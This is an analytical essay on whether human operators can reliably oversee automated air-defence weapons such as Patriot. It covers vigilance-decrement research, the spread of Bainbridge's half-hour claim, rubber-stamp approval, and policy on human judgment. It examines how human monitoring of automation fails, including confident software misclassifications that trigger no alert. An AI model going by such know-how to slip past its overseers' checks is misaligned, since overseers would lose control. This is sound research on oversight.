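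The Army tested one training tool. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, built desktop lessons around an imaginary air defense mission in the southeastern United States. Soldiers at Fort Bragg reported significant improvement in six of the 11 areas of understanding and skill that they rated, but self-ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. The lessons might help prevent another Tornado shootdown, but they teach decisions about events the crew has already noticed, so the trial does not show whether a crew would notice a threat late in a watch.

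### Stimulants, selection and sensors

Amphetamine helped Mackworth's observers, but more stimulation is not always better. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, explain that people perform vigilance tasks poorly when activity in the locus coeruleus, a brain region that releases norepinephrine, is too low or too high. A stimulant might help a drowsy operator at four in the morning but impair the same person's performance during a raid. It can also delay the sleep the operator needs before the next shift.

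Prendez reviewed 52 studies and sorted their remedies into 18 types. The most sustainable in real workplaces were sleep and breaks, things people eat or drink, meditation, and changes to the task. But a remedy that is easy to sustain may do little to improve detection. In the laboratory, brief whiffs of peppermint, a mild substitute for a drug, increased detections, although people found the task just as demanding.

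Selection would mean choosing people who are already better at keeping watch. *Individual Differences in Vigilance Task Performance* (2025) notes that earlier research links cognitive ability with better vigilance. The gain from testing recruits would probably be modest. If test scores correlated 0.3 with detection on the job, choosing the top-scoring half of the candidates would raise average performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Results on visual and auditory tasks often correlate weakly, so the test would have to resemble the console. The experienced controllers in the FAA's simulation also slowed about as much as students did, which suggests that better operators still need breaks. An air defense branch that is short of trained people also cannot reject half of its candidates.

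Sensors might warn of a lapse before it matters. In Prendez's healthcare studies, heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and eye movements helped to predict vigilance, as did sleep and surroundings. Prediction worked best when it combined both kinds of data. In the FAA's air traffic experiment, however, heart rate and skin conductance did not distinguish the group that slowed down.

A lapse detector would also be one more alarm. For example, a sensor that checks every minute might catch 80 percent of lapsed minutes and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. In a 12-hour shift with 14 lapsed minutes, it would give about 11 true warnings and 35 false ones. An operator would soon want to switch it off. The crew could instead use it as a prompt for the second operator to ask a question or offer a break.

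### Long watches with very rare signals

None of these trials tested a remedy over a 12-hour watch with only one or two signals. Mackworth's signals were among the rarest, but his rest group watched for only an hour in all. The sentries watched for three hours with no remedy. Prendez's drivers faced a single takeover, but they were warned of it.

A proper trial is feasible if the signals are artificial. Ten consoles, each showing one test signal per 12-hour shift, could produce about 400 signals in 20 days. That is enough to tell 80 percent detection from 90 percent if half the signals are shown with the remedy and half without. Running the trial in simulators would remove the risk of a launch, but the operators would know that no real attack could come. A real attack would still be possible on live consoles, but the trial would depend on safeguards to stop people or software from firing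 at a test signal.

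## The half-hour limit in arguments about human oversight of weapons

Several writers on automation treat it as settled that even a motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which little happens, though evidence about very long watches is scarce. If they are right, an operator assigned to stop an automated weapon's mistakes is reliable for only a small part of each watch.

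### From Mackworth's clock to autonomous weapons

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth's clock test, in which detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes. Shalev describes Mackworth's aim as finding the best shift length for airborne radar operators. It can be right to relieve an operator after half an hour even if they would go on detecting most signals for another hour.

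*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly concerned industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge turned his result into a limit on what people can do, calling it "impossible" for anyone, however motivated, to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an audible automatic alarm has to do it.

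Mackworth's results don't support a claim that strong. His observers got worse but did not become incapable. Detection rose sharply after a telephone message urging them to try harder, so motivation may have mattered. "Very little happens" is also a poor description of the clock test, in which a pointer moved every second. It fits an industrial control room much better, but the test did not reproduce one.

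Bainbridge had another objection to human monitoring that does not depend on the length of the watch. If designers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. At best, the operator can judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" too. In air defense it may be the more serious problem, because an operator with ten seconds could not check how the software classified a track, even with perfect attention.

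Hawley and colleagues applied the half-hour limit to air defense in their 2005 Army report. Their sentence on the limit follows Bainbridge's almost phrase by phrase, and they repeated her point that operators can keep a log without taking in what they write. But they wrote "difficult", which is closer to the evidence than her "impossible", and cited a 1982 book by D. R. Davies and Raja Parasuraman instead of Mackworth. The book is a surprising source for a single time limit, because *Vigilance and Target Detection* credits it with classifying tasks by how much they demand of the observer.

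By 2017 Hawley no longer used the half-hour limit. He wrote that staying highly vigilant for a long time is "very difficult" when nothing unusual happens, and that expecting it of people who monitor automation is "an unrealistic performance expectation". The claim, once made about plant design, was now part of a debate about regulating weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published his paper in a series that also included a primer on autonomous weapons for United Nations delegates.

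Other writers kept different parts of Bainbridge's claim. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a blog post, keeps her "impossible" but replaces her half-hour with "long periods". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) omits both the "impossible" and the half-hour, and describes attention drifting when people supervise highly reliable systems for a long time. This combines the effect of time with a separate effect of reliability, which gives people a reason to check less even at the start of a watch.

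| Source | Staying attentive is | Time limit | What the person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 1983 | "Impossible" | About half an hour | A source on which very little happens |
| Hawley and colleagues, 2005 | "Difficult" | About half an hour | A source on which little is happening |
| Hawley, 2017 | "Very difficult" | A long period | An automated system when nothing unusual happens |
| Human Factors 101, 2020 | "Impossible" | Long periods | An automated system |
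| *Human-controllable AI*, 2025 | Subject to gradual distraction | A long time | A highly reliable autonomous system |

### Less effective or ineffective

The argument that a human monitor is a weak safeguard has three premises: detection declines on long watches, monitoring an engagement console is such a watch, and an operator can intervene only after detecting that something is wrong.

Experiments support a decline on average, but the word "effective" does not specify its size. Suppose an operator detects 85 percent of signals in the first half-hour and 75 percent after that. Over a four-hour watch, the average is about 76 percent. If a fresh operator took over every half-hour, it would be 85 percent. The single operator therefore misses about 24 signals in 100, and changing operators would catch roughly nine of them. The other 15 would go unnoticed even with a half-hour limit, so the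 limit does not separate safe monitoring from useless monitoring.

A strict limit would also require more handovers, which take time. Bainbridge noted that operators in industrial plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone taking over an air defense console may need a similar amount of time to learn the pattern of friendly traffic.

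### Laboratory and console

Whether a console produces the same kind of decline depends on how closely the work resembles a laboratory task.

| Feature | Typical laboratory task | Engagement console | Likely effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Often 5 to 60 events a minute | Few tracks on a quiet watch, many in a raid | Less decline when quiet, more in a raid |
| Signal clarity | Brief and often faint | Symbols usually stay visible, but a wrong label looks like a right one | Fewer missed tracks, little help with wrong labels |
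| Alerts | Usually none | Warnings about threats the software recognizes | Less need to search, but no warning of the software's own mistakes |
| Other duties | Usually none | Radio calls, equipment checks and several tracks | Less monotony, but more reason to trust the software |
| Teamwork | Usually one observer | A small crew linked to other units | Some lapses caught, but shared mistakes remain |
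| Watch length | Usually three hours at most | Duty periods of 12 to 24 hours | More fatigue, with an unknown effect late in the watch |
| Stakes | Low | Lives in the air and on the ground | More effort, and more pressure when deciding |

Event rate is probably the most important difference. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that several investigators regard it as the most influential physical feature of a task. Detection gets worse at faster rates even when signals make up the same share of events. The half-hour claim concerns a source of information on which little happens, but the steepest declines tend to appear when observers have to judge many events. Mackworth's clock is therefore a poor model of a night with ten tracks an hour, although such a night can still cause problems such as boredom and sleepiness.

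Clearer signals help, but they don't eliminate the decline. The same chapter reports that people detect longer signals more often, with the benefit leveling off at about four seconds, and a track on a console usually lasts far longer than that. In another FAA experiment, 28 people with no experience as controllers spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display that always showed 16 targets. Ten signals appeared every half-hour, each a change in the letters or numbers on the screen. Response times and missed signals increased significantly, whereas people had missed almost nothing in the agency's earlier two-hour sessions.

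Alerts do much of what Bainbridge wanted, because they free the operator from searching the whole display. But they can't distinguish a real attacker from an airliner that the software has misidentified as one, since both trigger the same alert. The operator may then give the right track full attention and still miss the error, which a decline in vigilance wouldn't explain. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had noticed the tracks they fired on.

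Other duties can affect how well people keep watch even after those duties end. In a 1990 experiment by Gluckman, people who went from two monitoring tasks to one did worse immediately after the switch than people who had done the single task throughout. A crew coming out of a raid might therefore watch a quiet sky less well than a crew that had seen nothing all night. A laboratory session that starts with a rested volunteer would not show this effect.

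The effect of teamwork is harder to judge. In 1994 Hawley pointed out that air defense operators work in teams, and that one team member was now a computer. Most vigilance experiments include neither the computer nor human colleagues, who can at least notice when someone has stopped watching.

High stakes do not seem to prevent a decline, since performance apparently fell among both Coastal Command's radar operators and NORAD's surveillance operators. A decline at a Patriot console is plausible, but there is no good reason to expect it at the half-hour mark, or to expect missed missiles and wrong labels to increase in the same way.

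### Noticing a mistake and stopping it

The premise that operators must detect a problem before they can intervene is strongest for automatic mode, where they cannot veto a mistaken engagement they have not noticed. In semi-automatic mode, the main danger to an airliner is that an operator approves an engagement without judging it properly.

An operator also needs more than the ability to notice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to direct attention and action, and the right intentions. Its example of lost self-control is someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The half-hour claim concerns only the self-control condition.

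In a hypothetical example, an operator notices 90 percent of mistaken engagements, recognizes half of those as mistakes, and acts in time on 60 percent of the ones recognized, stopping 27 percent overall. If attention declines and the operator notices only 75 percent, the share stopped drops to about 23 percent. Keeping the operator fresh would restore the lost four or five points, but training that raised recognition from 50 to 80 percent would bring even a tired operator to 36 percent.

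Some forms of human control don't require anyone to notice a mistake during the watch. Commanders can choose the mode, restrict the area in which a system may fire, or turn it off when friendly aircraft are due. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a related idea, advance control directives, in which people give instructions before an autonomous weapon acts. Such decisions can be bad, and circumstances can change afterward, but they don't depend on someone staying attentive late in a long shift.

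The strength of the remaining safeguard depends on how many mistaken recommendations the operator stops and how many correct ones the operator refuses. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 engagements, 10 of them mistaken, and the operator stops six of the 10. That is valuable if the alternative is to stop none. But if the operator also refuses 5 percent of the 990 correct recommendations, about 50 attackers get through or gain time. The argument establishes that a commander should not count on the operator to catch everything, but not that removing the operator would make people safer.

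### Rubber stamps, redesign and more automation

Some writers conclude that human monitoring is nominal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, reports a 2021 warning by Bode and Watts that a "human-in-the-loop" may end up pressing a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing. The paper attributes this to people having to move too fast, lacking the underlying data, or working in institutions that reward speed over checking, none of which requires a long watch. Hawley made a similar point about Patriot, writing that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

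This position is persuasive about crews who lack both the time and the knowledge to disagree, but it goes too far as a general description of human monitors. Skitka's students followed wrong advice about two times in three, which is alarming, but they would have followed it every time if they had simply been rubber-stamping it. They also had reliable instruments to check the advice against, which a console operator may not have.

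Others infer that the job has to change. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The last irony she described was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

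*The Sustained Attention Paradox* offers less hope for training. It observes that even experienced meditators have lapses of attention and argues for designing systems around those limits. Hawley's call for longer and harder training is compatible with this if the training teaches judgment. An expert may lose focus as often as a novice and still be far better at spotting an impossible flight path when focused. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests teaching crews about their own tendencies, such as neglecting places where they don't expect a signal and becoming more reluctant to report one over time. This would be easy to try, but knowing about these tendencies does not prevent lapses.

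*Meaningful human command* proposes that an autonomous platform's log could compress uneventful time and draw a person's attention when the system detects change or ambiguity. This would spare people much of the waiting, but it would work badly for confident mistakes, because software that has classified an airliner as a missile may detect no ambiguity and so not alert the operator.

Hawley also wanted organizations to change. He pointed to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people sustain what he called "intelligent wariness" in complex and unpredictable work. He did not think Patriot units met that standard, and he acknowledged that crews find it hard to stay wary all the time.

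The case for more automation is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against such attacks because operators who insist on handling each step could be overwhelmed. Bainbridge likewise thought that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She added that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Supporters of more automation therefore have to provide a reliable automatic response, and Patriot's continued misclassifications in tests show how hard that can be. *Human-controllable AI* instead proposes reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to what people can supervise, but slowing down against a ballistic missile may mean losing the chance to intercept it.

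Some researchers, including Elliott and Adams, doubt that laboratory results transfer to consoles. They have good evidence that the decrement can be small when signals are clear and lasting and operators make regular decisions. This evidence weakens any argument that rests on the half-hour limit alone. It does much less to show that human monitors are reliable, because overtrust, poor training and a lack of time can cause an operator to fail even at the start of a watch.

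### What policy asks of operators

The U.S. Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States avoided the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The department revised the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about judgment.

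*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* identifies two kinds of control in the policy. The first is control by design, which requires a weapon reliable and predictable enough for people to trust. The second is a "finger on the button", the ability to terminate an engagement, which the paper treats as an emergency measure of last resort. Unlike the first, it depends on someone paying attention during the engagement.

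"Appropriate" is a reasonable word for a policy that covers many different weapons, but it does not specify how attentive an operator must be or for how long. An operator could meet this standard in the first hour of a shift or the twelfth. The wording also leaves open whether approving a label without checking it counts as judgment.

According to Hawley, air and missile defense systems such as Patriot had already operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He cites a law that barred federal support for certain strategic missile defenses unless they fired only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". That law covered defenses against missiles early in flight, whereas Patriot engages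 them near the end. Even under such a rule, an operator who presses the button out of habit has arguably made an affirmative decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross instead supports a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them, according to *Meaningful human command*. A ban would not rely on a monitor's attention. It is less clear how it would apply to air defense systems, because they target missiles and drones but also aircraft with people inside.

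Any agreement from the 2026 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons would leave the same gap if it required human judgment or control but included no way to measure it. A standard for sustained attention would need to set a maximum watch length, the mistakes an operator must catch, and the share the operator must catch near the end of the watch. An army could test this by inserting one wrong label into the last hour of each simulated shift. If crews caught the wrong label in all of 29 shifts, the army could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent under those conditions. If they missed one, it would need 46 shifts with no other misses to be equally confident. The crews would know they were in a simulator, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.
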